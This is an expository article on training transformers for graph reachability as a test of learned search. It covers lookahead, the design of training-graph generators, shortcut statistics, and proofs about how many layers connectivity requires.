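# Graph connectivity as a test of whether transformers can learn search

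## Reachability as a search task for a transformer

Graph connectivity, or reachability, is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. Fast and exact methods for it have existed for more than half a century. Since late 2024, researchers have trained transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, on reachability problems to find out whether these networks can learn to search, and what prevents them when they don't.

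Search here means exploring alternatives until some sequence of steps reaches a goal, as in planning a journey or finding a proof. Early large language models were poor at it. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, gave GPT-3 and its fine-tuned version InstructGPT small logical puzzles, had the models write out their reasoning, and translated each sentence into formal logic to check it. Most individual deductions were valid, but when several valid deductions were available, the models sometimes chose one that did not help, and then often never reached the conclusion.

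Such a failure has at least three possible explanations, which Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The models may have seen too little suitable data, since long searches are rare in ordinary text. They may have too few parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Or the transformer architecture may be unsuited to the task, in which case neither more text nor a bigger model would fix the problem.

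Some language models can now plan, despite earlier claims that they cannot. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated planning tasks, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none. It is hard to tell why the newer models succeed, because they write long reasoning before they answer, in some cases up to a limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), and outsiders cannot vary what went into their training. Small transformers and artificial problems are better suited to studying the causes.

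### One problem, as sentences and as a graph

Saparov and colleagues illustrate the task with a problem about an animal, Alice. It has five rules, each of which is also an arrow between two numbered statements:

| Rule | Arrow |
|---|---|
| If Alice has fur, she sheds | 4 → 1 |
| If Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded | 8 → 3 |
| If Alice is warm-blooded, she can shiver | 3 → 6 |
| If Alice is a mammal, she has fur | 8 → 4 |
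| If Alice is a bird, she is warm-blooded | 2 → 3 |

Alice is a mammal (statement 8), and the task is to prove that she can shiver (statement 6). The right first step is to conclude that she is warm-blooded. Concluding that she has fur is just as valid, but it leads only to the conclusion that she sheds, and nothing follows from that.

The statements and arrows form a graph, which is a set of vertices (here the six statements) with edges (the arrows) joining some of them. This graph is directed, meaning that each edge runs one way. A path is a sequence of edges in which each begins where the previous one ends, and its length is the number of edges. The distance from one vertex to another is the length of the shortest path. The diameter of a graph is the largest such distance, counting only pairs that a path connects. The Alice graph has a diameter of 2. It is also a directed acyclic graph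 (DAG), meaning a directed graph in which no path returns to its starting vertex.

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) uses the term implicational logic for a logic whose only rules have the form "if A, then B". Finding a proof in this logic is the same task as finding a path in a directed graph where each proposition is a vertex and each rule is an edge from A to B. A proof repeatedly applies modus ponens, which concludes B from A and "if A, then B". A path from the premise to the goal therefore gives a proof, with one application of modus ponens per edge. Conversely, any proof of the goal contains a path, which can be found by tracing the rules back from the last step to the premise.

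Most reasoning needs more than graph reachability. A rule with two conditions ("if A and B, then C") is not an edge between two vertices, and in richer systems a single statement can have infinitely many immediate consequences. But almost any stronger logic contains implicational logic, so a system that cannot search graphs has no prospect of searching reliably in those logics. Success on graphs still does not establish success on mathematics.

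Two textbook methods solve the problem. Breadth-first search works outwards in rounds. From "mammal", the first round finds "warm-blooded" and "fur", and the second finds "sheds" and the goal, "can shiver". Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another. It might go from "mammal" to "fur" to "sheds", reach a dead end, return to "mammal", and only then try "warm-blooded" and "can shiver". Both methods visit each vertex and edge at most a fixed number of times, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

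### What a transformer does with the graph

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, so the graph has to be written as one. In the notation of Saparov and colleagues, each edge takes three tokens: the letter E, the vertex it leaves and the vertex it leads to. The first rule in the table becomes E 4 1, and the second becomes E 8 3. The five edges follow one another in the order of the table, and then comes the question, Q 8 6, which names the start and then the goal. The whole Alice problem takes eighteen tokens. The correct answer is the single token 3. The numbers are arbitrary and the edges come in random order, so only the edges themselves give any information about the answer. In the English version, prior knowledge can also help, because anyone who knows about animals might guess that shivering has to do with warm blood. Saparov and He found that GPT-3-era models went wrong much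 less often when the rules agreed with real-world facts. For that reason, most experiments in English use invented words, as in "if Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus."

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The main operation in a layer is attention, which lets each position gather information from others. Each position computes a query vector and a key vector, and the better its query matches another position's key, the more information it takes from that position. In the Alice sequence, for instance, the edge 3 6 could attend to the edge 8 3 because both contain vertex 3. It would copy the 8, and its position would then hold the fact that 6 is reachable from 8. Each layer also applies a small feed-forward network to every position separately. After the last layer, the network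 scores each possible output token and answers with the highest-scoring one.

A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input to output. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but the layers run in sequence and their number is fixed. A six-layer transformer therefore has six rounds of communication between positions, however far away the goal is. Breadth-first search needs one round for each edge on the shortest path to the goal. This mismatch makes search an interesting task for a transformer, because handling distances greater than its number of layers requires a faster method than advancing one edge per layer.

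Most language models use a causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The mask suits generating text from left to right, but it complicates searching a shuffled list of edges. Frydenlund (2025) explains in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the network has to learn one routing rule for an edge that comes before its continuation in the list and another for an edge that comes after it. In the Alice example, 3 6 can attend to the earlier edge 8 3, but 4 1 is at the front of the list and cannot attend to 8 4, so the network has to join "mammal", "fur" and "sheds" at the later edge. If the question comes last, a masked network also has to process all the edges without access to the start or the goal. Frydenlund puts the question first, while Saparov and colleagues put it last but leave the mask out of their main experiments.

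Training begins with random parameters. The network answers a batch of problems, a loss function measures how little probability it gave to the correct tokens, and gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the loss does not directly measure whether the network searches, training may settle on a cruder rule that also reduces the loss.

### Why reachability, and what a failure would mean

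An experimenter controls nearly everything about a reachability problem. A short program can compute the right answer, and another can generate unlimited new problems, although it takes care to avoid problems whose answers can be guessed without searching. Saparov and colleagues trained one small transformer, with six layers and inputs of at most 41 vertices, on 883 million examples, generating new ones throughout training. If a network fails under these conditions, a shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, and the experimenter can then vary the number of parameters.

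Researchers can also increase the difficulty gradually, which is partly why Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose the task in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. In some popular puzzles, the number of moves needed grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, so a model may fail only because it ran out of room to write. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give another reason to use the task in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. On typical random graphs, two vertices that each have many edges are probably connected, so a network can score well by counting edges. This rule fails on specially built graphs, which researchers can therefore use to check whether training produced a search or only a shortcut.

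In the three-way question about data, parameters and architecture, "the architecture" covers two different problems. The first is expressivity, or whether any setting of the parameters makes the network compute reachability. The second is learnability, or whether training finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and computing. A proof of expressivity typically constructs the parameters by hand and does not address training. A proof that no such setting exists rules out both expressivity and learnability, but a failed training run cannot show that no setting exists.

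Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified two-layer transformer, with identity matrices as its parameters, can correctly determine connectivity in every undirected graph of diameter up to 9. They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices. These were almost perfect on new graphs generated the same way. But when they were tested on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, whose diameter is exactly 9, the share of graphs they got entirely right fell to nearly zero. The proof covers only the simplified transformer, so it helps explain this failure only if the ordinary ones are similar in the relevant respects. Still, a lack of expressive power seems unlikely to be the cause.

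Learnability also depends on the training procedure, which the original list of possible causes leaves out. The same network may fail when it trains on problems of every difficulty from the start and succeed when the difficulty rises in stages. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference. A claim that "transformers cannot learn to search" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training method as well as the network.

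### The versions of the task

Researchers do not all set the same task under the name of connectivity. The versions differ first in what the network has to produce:

| Version | Answer for the Alice graph |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for one pair (is 6 reachable from 8?) | Yes |
| The whole connectivity matrix (which vertices are reachable from which?) | A 6 × 6 grid of zeros and ones, with 14 ones if every vertex counts as reachable from itself |
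| The next vertex on a path from 8 to 6 | 3 |
| The full path from 8 to 6 | 8, 3, 6 |

A reliable yes-or-no solver could also find the next vertex by checking whether the goal is reachable from each vertex directly after the start. Here, it is reachable from 3 but not from 4. This takes several questions, whereas a network predicting the next vertex has to do the equivalent work within the layers of a single forward pass. The next-vertex task is easier in other respects. Saparov and colleagues generate only problems whose goal is reachable, so the network never has to establish that no path exists and can answer by ruling out every branch but one. They also accept any next vertex that lies on a path to the goal.

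The accuracy a model can get by guessing also varies between papers. With two branches leading out of the start, a blind guess at the next vertex is right half the time, and with sixteen branches it is right one time in sixteen. Ye and colleagues, who use the matrix version, count a graph as solved only when every entry is right, so blind guessing almost never succeeds. An accuracy of 50 per cent may therefore be no better than chance in one paper but respectable in another.

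The matrix experiments also use undirected graphs, whose edges run both ways. If the edges of the Alice graph were undirected, one could walk from "bird" through "warm-blooded" to "mammal", although neither statement follows from the other. All six vertices would be connected, and all 36 entries of the matrix would be ones. The task is then to sort vertices into connected components. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses this version, but in training the target for a connected pair is 1 divided by the number of vertices in its component, which would be one sixth for every pair in the Alice graph. In the input, each vertex has its own token that already records all its neighbours, whereas a network reading a shuffled edge list must first collect them.

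The difficulty of the full-path version also depends heavily on the graph. Frydenlund uses star-shaped graphs, in which several chains of equal length lead out from the start and one of them ends at the goal. The network writes out the whole chain, but only choosing the chain is hard, because after that each vertex has a single edge leading on.

In all the work described so far, the input contains the graph, and every problem uses a new one. Roy and Saparov instead fix one graph for the whole of training and never show it. The input is just two vertices, the answer is yes or no, and the network has to learn the graph's structure into its parameters from the answers for many pairs. It has no edge list to search, but it can place the vertices in some internal arrangement from which reachability can be read off. Its success therefore mainly reflects how well the graph fits such an arrangement,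 and is little evidence that the network can search an unfamiliar graph.

Two experiments produced very different results. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) includes a yes-or-no test on random DAGs of 5 to 35 vertices, with each vertex number written in binary. It reports that transformers answering directly did no better than chance except on very small graphs. Saparov and colleagues obtained near-perfect answers to the next-vertex question on graphs of up to 41 vertices. The experiments differ in the question, the encoding and the mix of training graphs, so it is unclear from these results alone which difference explains the gap.

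### Lookahead

Neither the number of vertices nor the distance to the goal is a good measure of how much searching a next-vertex problem requires. A large graph can require little search if the goal is close to the start. The graphs in the hard category of NLGraph, an older benchmark, have at least 26 vertices, but they are so densely connected that, by Rameshkumar and colleagues' calculation, the goal is on average fewer than two steps from the start. Finding the next vertex can also be easy when the goal is far away, because if only one edge leaves the start, there is only one vertex to choose.

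Saparov and colleagues therefore grade problems by lookahead, the number of steps one must search from the start before the right next vertex can be told from the wrong ones. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, let the S_i be the paths that leave the start and otherwise share no vertex with P, and let bars stand for length. Then the lookahead is

L = min(|P|, max |S_i|).

L is a minimum because a search can identify the right branch either by following it to the goal or by following every wrong branch to its end. For Alice, P is mammal → warm-blooded → shiver, which has length 2. The only false branch, mammal → fur → sheds, also has length 2, so L = min(2, 2) = 2.

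If further rules led from shivering to a goal ten steps from "mammal", the path length would be 10, but the lookahead would still be 2, because the fur branch would still end at "sheds" and the remaining branch would have to be correct. The lookahead would rise to 10 only if the false branch also grew to ten steps. A generator of hard problems therefore has to build long false branches as well as distant goals.

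Rameshkumar and colleagues compute lookahead with a modified breadth-first search. It labels each vertex it finds with the first step that led there, and it stops when it reaches the goal or when all the vertices in the current round share a label. On the Alice graph it stops in the second round, which matches the formula. But when a false branch ends before the search reaches the goal, the procedure takes one more round to detect that the branch has ended, so its count is one higher than the formula's. Huang and colleagues give a lookahead of 3 for a family-tree problem whose false branch has two steps, where the formula would give 2. When lookahead values in two papers differ by one, the cause may only be this difference in counting.

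### Why writing out the steps does not settle the matter

Language models can write intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. Each new token gets its own forward pass, so the model doesn't have to find the answer in a single pass. This may seem to reduce search to a series of small, easy steps.

In the Alice example, the difficulty is all in the first step. Before writing anything, the model must work out that "fur" leads nowhere or that "warm-blooded" leads to the goal. This is the next-vertex task with a lookahead of 2, and the model must do it in one forward pass. Once it has written that Alice is warm-blooded, only one rule applies, so the rest of the proof requires no search. Saparov and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a model that writes only the proof and must never take a wrong turn has to search within its forward passes at every fork.

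Alternatively, the model can write out its search, including wrong turns, as in "mammal, fur, sheds, back to mammal, warm-blooded, shiver". Each move then requires little foresight, but the text can grow with the whole explored part of the graph, and the model has to keep track of what it has already visited. Whether training teaches this reliably is a separate empirical question.

A transformer can do part of a search silently, inside the forward pass, and write out the rest. Huang and colleagues treat the silent part as determining how often a reasoning model commits to a wrong branch, and hence how much it must write. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) makes this tradeoff precise for depth-first search. In its construction, the network checks before each written move whether the goal is reachable within a certain radius, and each additional layer doubles that radius. In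 the Alice graph, checking two steps ahead from "mammal" is enough to avoid the detour through "fur".

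## Generating unlimited training graphs without giving away the answer

Every version of the task needs a generator, a program that produces graphs together with the correct answers. The hard part is choosing graphs that a model can solve only by searching.

### An earlier failure in logic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ran into this difficulty with logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave some facts and some rules with up to three conditions ("if A and B, then C"), and asked whether a given statement followed from them. A puzzle had 5 to 30 statements, at most four times as many rules, and needed at most six steps of reasoning. The network was BERT, a pretrained transformer with twelve layers. Zhang and colleagues could set its parameters by hand so that it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, which showed that its architecture was capable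 of the task.

If every possible puzzle is equally likely, more than 99.99 per cent of the sample has exactly 30 statements and 120 rules, because there are far more ways to write a large puzzle than a small one. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other samplers. The rules-first sampler draws the size of the puzzle, then the facts and rules, and finally computes which statements follow. The labels-first sampler assigns true or false to each statement, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either sampler can produce any puzzle. The researchers drew 560,000 puzzles from each, with equal numbers at every depth of reasoning, and trained one network on each set.

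| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Accuracy at 2 steps | Accuracy at 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 53.0% | 69.2% |

Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. A network that had learned to reason would do equally well on puzzles from either program, so these networks had learned something else. A network trained on a mixture of the two datasets did almost perfectly on new puzzles from the same mixture, but its accuracy fell to 55.2 per cent on six-step puzzles when a slight change to the labels-first sampler gave statements more alternative proofs.

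A network can use the number of rules to guess the answer instead of reasoning. Among the rules-first puzzles with more than 40 rules, the answer was usually yes. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so this correlation will appear in almost any dataset that isn't specifically built to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues could rebalance their data to remove this correlation over most of the range of rule counts. They argue that there are countless other such statistics, many of them complicated, and that removing all of them together is infeasible.

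Graphs leak the answer in the same way, through the edge-counting shortcut that Ye and colleagues describe. The next-vertex task removes this shortcut because the goal is always reachable, but other leaks remain, and their number depends on the generator. Saparov and colleagues compare three generators, which they call the naive, star and balanced distributions.

### Random graphs, where deep searches hardly occur

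The naive generator works as follows:

1. Draw the number of vertices at random, from 3 up to the largest number the input can hold, and place them in a row.
2. Give each vertex some parents, meaning vertices with an edge leading to it. It gets one parent with probability 5/8, and two, three or four parents with probability 1/8 each. Choose the parents at random from the vertices to its left, or take all of those if there are too few.
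3. Renumber the vertices at random.
4. Pick a start and a goal at random. If no path leads from the start to the goal, or the problem is too long for the input, discard it and begin again.

All edges run to the right, so no path can return to where it began. The renumbering hides this order. Without the renumbering, every edge would lead from a lower number to a higher one, and a network could rule out any neighbour of the start whose number was higher than the goal's.

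The method adapts Erdős and Rényi's random graph model, in which every possible edge appears with the same probability. The limit of four parents per vertex keeps the graphs sparse, since the goal is seldom far away in a dense graph. Saparov and colleagues state that the generator can produce every DAG within this limit. As printed, however, the rule allows only the leftmost vertex to have no parents, so it could not produce the Alice graph, where both "mammal" and "bird" have none.

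Hard problems are rare in these graphs, even with few edges. Each step back from the goal to a parent jumps to a random vertex further left, on average about halfway to the beginning of the row, so a few steps reach the beginning. If every vertex had only one parent, the expected distance from the first vertex to the forty-first would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40, or about 4.3 steps. Additional parents can only shorten that distance, and a randomly chosen start is usually closer to the goal than the first vertex is. A large lookahead also requires a false branch of the same length, separate from the true path, in the same small graph.

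Saparov and colleagues report that naive problems become exponentially rarer as lookahead increases. Most have a lookahead of 1 or 2. The researchers plotted the lookaheads of 10 million naive graphs with 41 vertices and concluded that lookaheads above 6 are possible but "astronomically unlikely".

This matters because easy problems do not require a search. When the lookahead is 1, a network can always answer correctly by choosing the goal if it is next to the start, and otherwise choosing any neighbour that has an outgoing edge. A network that learns this rule and a slightly longer one for lookahead 2 answers most problems in the naive distribution correctly, so learning more would reduce its loss only slightly.

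### Stars

The star generator easily produces large lookaheads. It builds the same kind of star that Frydenlund uses, with k chains of L vertices each. The lookahead is L whenever there are at least two chains, because every false branch is as long as the true one. Saparov and colleagues sample k and L uniformly, so long searches are as common as short ones.

All stars have the same shape, however. The start is the only vertex without a parent, and every other vertex has exactly one. A network can therefore work backwards from the goal by following the only incoming edge at each step. This works on stars and takes as many steps as the chain is long, but it fails on graphs where paths merge. In the naive distribution, three vertices in eight draw two or more parents.

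### The balanced distribution

The balanced generator begins with something close to a star and then disturbs it:

1. Choose a lookahead L and lay down a main chain of L edges. Its first vertex is the start and its last is the goal.
2. Draw a number B of rival branches, at least one, and a number u of spare vertices, from 0 to 6. The graph will have L(B + 1) + 1 + u vertices, or the maximum for the input if that is smaller.
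3. Attach B further chains to the start. Each has L or L + 1 edges, with equal probability, as long as there are vertices to spare.
4. Lead an incoming chain of random length, possibly zero, into the start.
5. Add the remaining vertices one at a time. Each gets between zero and three children and between zero and three parents, and at least one of either. Vertices that already have many edges are more likely to receive another.
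6. Renumber all the vertices at random, and discard the graph if it does not fit the input.

For example, let L = 5, B = 2 and u = 3. The graph then has 5 × 3 + 1 + 3 = 19 vertices, six of them in the main chain. If the first rival has five edges and the second has six, they add 11 vertices, which makes 17. If the incoming chain has one edge, it adds the 18th vertex, and the 19th attaches at random. Three branches leave the start. The true path has length 5 and the longest false branch has length 6, so the lookahead is min(5, 6) = 5.

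The generator picks the nineteenth vertex's parents at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to 1/2 plus its current number of outgoing edges. The start has three outgoing edges and a weight of 3.5, while the last vertex of a chain has none and a weight of 0.5, so the start is seven times as likely to be picked. The generator picks children by the same rule, using incoming edges, and excludes any choice that would close a cycle. Over many additions, this produces a few vertices with many edges, as in scale-free graphs.

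Each of these features defeats a rule that would otherwise work:

| Feature | Rule it defeats |
|---|---|
| Every lookahead is equally frequent | Look one or two steps ahead, then guess |
| Rivals are at least as long as the main chain | Take the branch that continues longest |
| An incoming chain leads to the start | Ignore the start named in the question and find the only vertex without a parent |
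| Extra vertices have several parents or children | Step back from the goal along the only incoming edge |
| Vertex numbers are random | Infer the order of the vertices from their numbers |

A branch that has L + 1 edges when it is attached is always a rival, and this is the one regularity that remains. It helps a network little, because detecting it requires following the branch for more steps than it takes to find the goal.

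The size of the input sets a ceiling on L. The main chain and a single rival share only the start, so together they need 2L + 1 vertices. With 41 vertices available, L can be at most 20. (The printed upper limit for B, which is 40 divided by L and rounded down, leaves out the main chain. At L = 20 it allows two rivals, though only one fits.)

Each edge takes up three tokens, so an input of 128 tokens holds at most 41 edges. A connected graph of 41 vertices already needs 40, so the largest balanced graphs can have only one edge more than a tree. The extra vertices are added to create merging paths, but such paths must be scarce in these graphs. Vertices in the naive distribution have 1.75 parents on average, so most naive graphs with 30 or more vertices have too many edges to fit.

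The extra vertices can also make a problem easier than intended. If one of them has the start as a parent and the goal as a child, it creates a two-step path between them, and the lookahead drops to 2. The published description includes no check against this. The lookaheads are therefore evenly spread in the chains the generator builds, but only approximately so in the finished graphs.

### Fresh examples, test examples and correct answers

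Saparov and colleagues use streaming training, in which a generator supplies new problems for every batch until training stops, so they don't need a fixed training set. They do this to imitate a practically inexhaustible body of text. It also means the network gains very little by memorising individual problems. Researchers can also change the mix of problems during training. Huang and colleagues found that with a curriculum, which trains on easy problems first, networks reached 98 per cent accuracy 1.25 to 2.27 times faster at target lookaheads from 96 to 128.

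A test still needs problems the network has not seen. Saparov and colleagues set aside the first few batches for testing and remove any exact copies of those problems from all later batches. This filter matters mostly for small graphs, which have so few possible encodings that they are bound to recur among hundreds of millions of examples. But it treats each of the 120 possible orders of the Alice graph's five edges as a different problem, so a network may have trained on a reshuffled copy of a small test problem. For graphs of 20 or 30 vertices, such copies are too improbable to explain a high score.

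A graph can contain several paths from the start to the goal. During training, the program picks one of these paths at random and uses its first step as the correct answer. If there are two paths that begin with different vertices, the best a network can do is give each vertex a probability of one half. Its loss on that problem is then ln 2, about 0.69, even if it has searched the graph perfectly. If the test also compared the network's answer with one randomly chosen path, a perfect searcher would fail half the time, so Saparov and colleagues accept any vertex on a path to the goal.

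### The same network trained on different graphs

To measure how much the generator matters, Saparov and colleagues trained identically designed networks on the three distributions. Each network had six layers with one attention head per layer, took inputs of 128 tokens, and trained on 883 million examples in batches of 1,024. The researchers then tested every network on new problems from all three generators, separately for each lookahead.

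The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even at a lookahead of 5. Its training data included problems of that depth, but they were too rare to have much influence. Generating more data the same way would not have increased their share.

Training on stars gave reasonable results on the balanced distribution and weaker ones on the naive distribution. A likely cause of the weaker results is the narrow range of shapes in the training graphs. A shortage of long searches cannot be the cause, because the star generator makes every length equally common. Frydenlund remarks that balanced graphs are closely related to stars, which would explain why the network did better on them than on random graphs.

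The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three distributions. Its score on naive graphs is the most informative, since it had never trained on that generator. BERT failed this kind of test when Zhang and colleagues switched samplers, but the two results are compatible because the tasks differ in several ways. BERT had to give yes-or-no answers about rules with several conditions, and it went through a fixed set of puzzles twenty times. The balanced distribution may still have statistical leaks, but any that remain did not stop this network from learning a method that also works on stars and random graphs.

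A fourth network was trained only on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12. It could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher. Another six-layer network had learned lookaheads up to 20 when its training data included them, so the number of layers was not the limit. Of the three possible explanations for failures of search, the limit came from the data, even though the network had seen 883 million examples. A standard breadth-first search has no such limit, so what this network learned was fitted at least partly to the lookaheads in its training data.

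These experiments are better evidence of what training can achieve than of what it usually achieves. Frydenlund points out that the accuracies come from a best model, not an average over repeated runs, and that results on this task vary a good deal with the random starting parameters. Frydenlund also doubts that blocking shortcuts fully explains why balanced graphs work, and suggests that "shortcuts are probably the symptom, not the illness". On this view, a varied set of graphs helps because it contains many smaller versions of the full problem, from which a network can learn the search piece by piece. Comparing the distributions cannot separate the two explanations, because the balanced generator differs from the others both in blocking shortcuts and in the variety of its graphs.

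### How much of the problem space training can cover

Unlimited examples might seem to guarantee that a network eventually sees everything. A count of the possible problems shows how far this is from true. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives the count for these stars, under the name path-star graphs. Let there be D arms with M vertices each, including the shared start, so that the graph has D(M − 1) + 1 vertices. If the labels come from a set of size |V|, the number of problems is

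Z = D × |V|! / (|V| − D(M − 1) − 1)!

The fraction is the number of ways to give every vertex a different label, and the factor D is the number of possible goals. Two arms of five vertices that share one vertex make a graph of nine. With nine labels, the formula gives 2 × 9! = 725,760 problems. With 100 labels, it gives 2 × 100 × 99 × … × 92, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. (The formula treats the arms as ordered, so it counts each two-armed problem twice, but this does not affect the comparison.) The graph has the same shape in both cases and the network makes the same choice between two arms, so the extra problems come only from having more labels.

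For a star with two arms of 20 edges and 41 labels, the formula gives about 6.7 × 10⁴⁹ problems. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million examples in their experiment, a tiny fraction of that number, so their best network cannot have succeeded by seeing most of the problems. It needed examples of the relevant kinds, such as long searches, merging paths and start nodes that have parents. Generating more graphs does not supply these examples if the generator rarely produces them. A theory of which graphs lead training to a general algorithm came only later.

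The size of the space matters even more when the training set is fixed. In the 2024 experiments, Frydenlund used 2 million problems with 100 labels and trained on them for up to 100 passes. With so many possible labellings, practically no graph appears twice with different goals. A network can then link the answer to accidental features of each graph without using the goal. In many runs, the loss on the training problems fell while the loss on new ones diverged from it, even though the program reshuffled the edges before every pass.

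To address this, Frydenlund added "structured samples", which repeat a graph from the batch with a different goal. Since everything else stays the same, only the goal can account for the different answer. For a transformer without a causal mask, on graphs with two arms, the number of successful runs rose from 4 of 11 to all 11. With a larger network and five arms, it rose from 2 to 11. The gain did not extend to transformers with a causal mask, which overfitted less but still failed whenever the edges came in random order.

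In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund replaced the fixed dataset with streaming and used only as many labels as the graph has vertices. One experiment allows a comparison with the older conditions. It trained masked transformers on an easier variant of the task, in which the question could name any vertex of the arm as the goal. Under the new conditions, 16 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 3 of 20 with a fixed dataset, 100 labels and the question placed after the graph. All three conditions changed together, so the effect of each is unknown.

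Training on every possible problem does not guarantee success either. With nine labels and 100 million training examples, each problem with two arms of five vertices appears more than a hundred times on average, ignoring edge order. Yet on the ordinary version of the task, all five of Frydenlund's runs on these graphs chose the right arm only half the time, because standard next-token training gave the network almost no signal about that choice.

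## How many layers reachability needs

How far a transformer with a given number of layers can search a graph in a single forward pass is a question of expressivity, so researchers can answer much of it with proofs, without training a network.

### Reachability as matrix multiplication

Write the graph as an n × n matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge leads from i to j, and a 0 otherwise. Put a 1 in every diagonal entry too, as if each vertex had an edge to itself (a self-loop). Multiplying A by itself gives

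(A²)ᵢⱼ = Σₘ Aᵢₘ Aₘⱼ.

A term of the sum is 1 only if one edge leads from i to m and another from m to j, so the entry counts the two-step walks from i to j. Likewise, the entries of Aᵏ count walks of k steps. Because the self-loops allow a walk to stay at the same vertex for a step, an entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when the distance from i to j is at most k. No shortest path among n vertices has more than n − 1 edges, so the positive entries of Aⁿ⁻¹ are exactly those for which j is reachable from i.

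The ends of a ten-vertex chain are nine edges apart. A search that adds one edge per step takes nine steps to get from one end to the other. Repeated squaring computes A², A⁴, A⁸ and A¹⁶, and covers the chain in four steps.

| Step | Distance covered, one edge per step | Distance covered, repeated squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | |

The first of the nine steps uses only edges already in A, so the nine steps take eight multiplications, while squaring takes four. Squaring is faster because it joins two long paths at a midpoint. Row 1 of A⁴ extends to vertex 5 and row 5 extends to vertex 9, so one more squaring connects vertices 1 and 9.

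Squaring a matrix takes more total work than breadth-first search. The ordinary method goes through all n³ combinations of a start, a midpoint and an end, whereas breadth-first search examines each edge about once. The extra work is worthwhile for a transformer because it processes positions in parallel and only its layers must run one after another.

### Logarithmic depth is enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turn repeated squaring into explicit transformer weights. Their input consists of the n² entries of the adjacency matrix, one token each, followed by n³ blank padding tokens and the start and goal. The position for the pair (i, j) stores B_ℓ(i, j), which is true if a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from i to j. Each padding position stands for a triple and stores whether two such paths meet at k. Two layers then double the distance:

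C_ℓ₊₁(i, k, j) = B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j)

B_ℓ₊₁(i, j) = C_ℓ₊₁(i, k, j) for at least one k

In the Alice graph, B₀ is true for the pairs ("mammal", "warm-blooded") and ("warm-blooded", "can shiver"). The padding position for these three statements combines the two facts, and B₁ becomes true for ("mammal", "can shiver").

Seventeen layers prepare the positions and one more reads off the answer, so the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for both directed and undirected graphs. Thus 32 layers suffice for 128 vertices and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. The construction also needs padding tokens, 2.1 million of them for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Because it uses at least 18 layers for any graph, it does not apply to the six-layer networks that Saparov and colleagues trained.

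Depth here grows with the number of vertices, but the ten-vertex chain suggests that it should depend on distance. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove such a result in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. They compare transformers with massively parallel computation, a model of computing in which many machines each hold a small part of the input. In each round, the machines compute on what they hold and then exchange messages. One attention layer can deliver one round's messages, so a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any such R-round procedure, provided the machines' memories are small enough.

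The connectivity algorithm in *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* (2021) can be converted into a transformer that finds the connected components of every undirected graph whose components have diameter at most D. This transformer has O(log D) layers, meaning at most a constant times log D. Its width, the length of the vector at each position, needs to grow only as a small power of the input length.

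Training can find a doubling method, at least on a simpler task. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky gave networks a string of letters and a number of hops. A hop finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string baebcabebdea, one hop from the final a leads to b, and a second leads to c. When trained on strings of 100 letters, networks with four layers could do up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16. This agrees with their construction, which needs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k hops. But each letter in the string leads to only one place, so the task involves no choice between branches.

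### Whether fewer layers could be enough

The known lower bounds on depth for connectivity all rest on unproven assumptions. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky derive theirs from the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which concerns a graph that is either one ring of N vertices or two separate rings of N/2. With twenty vertices, for example, every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, and its surroundings look the same up to four steps away. According to the conjecture, parallel machines whose memory is well below N need on the order of log N rounds to tell the cases apart. Such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth, so a very shallow transformer for connectivity would give a faster parallel algorithm than the conjecture allows.

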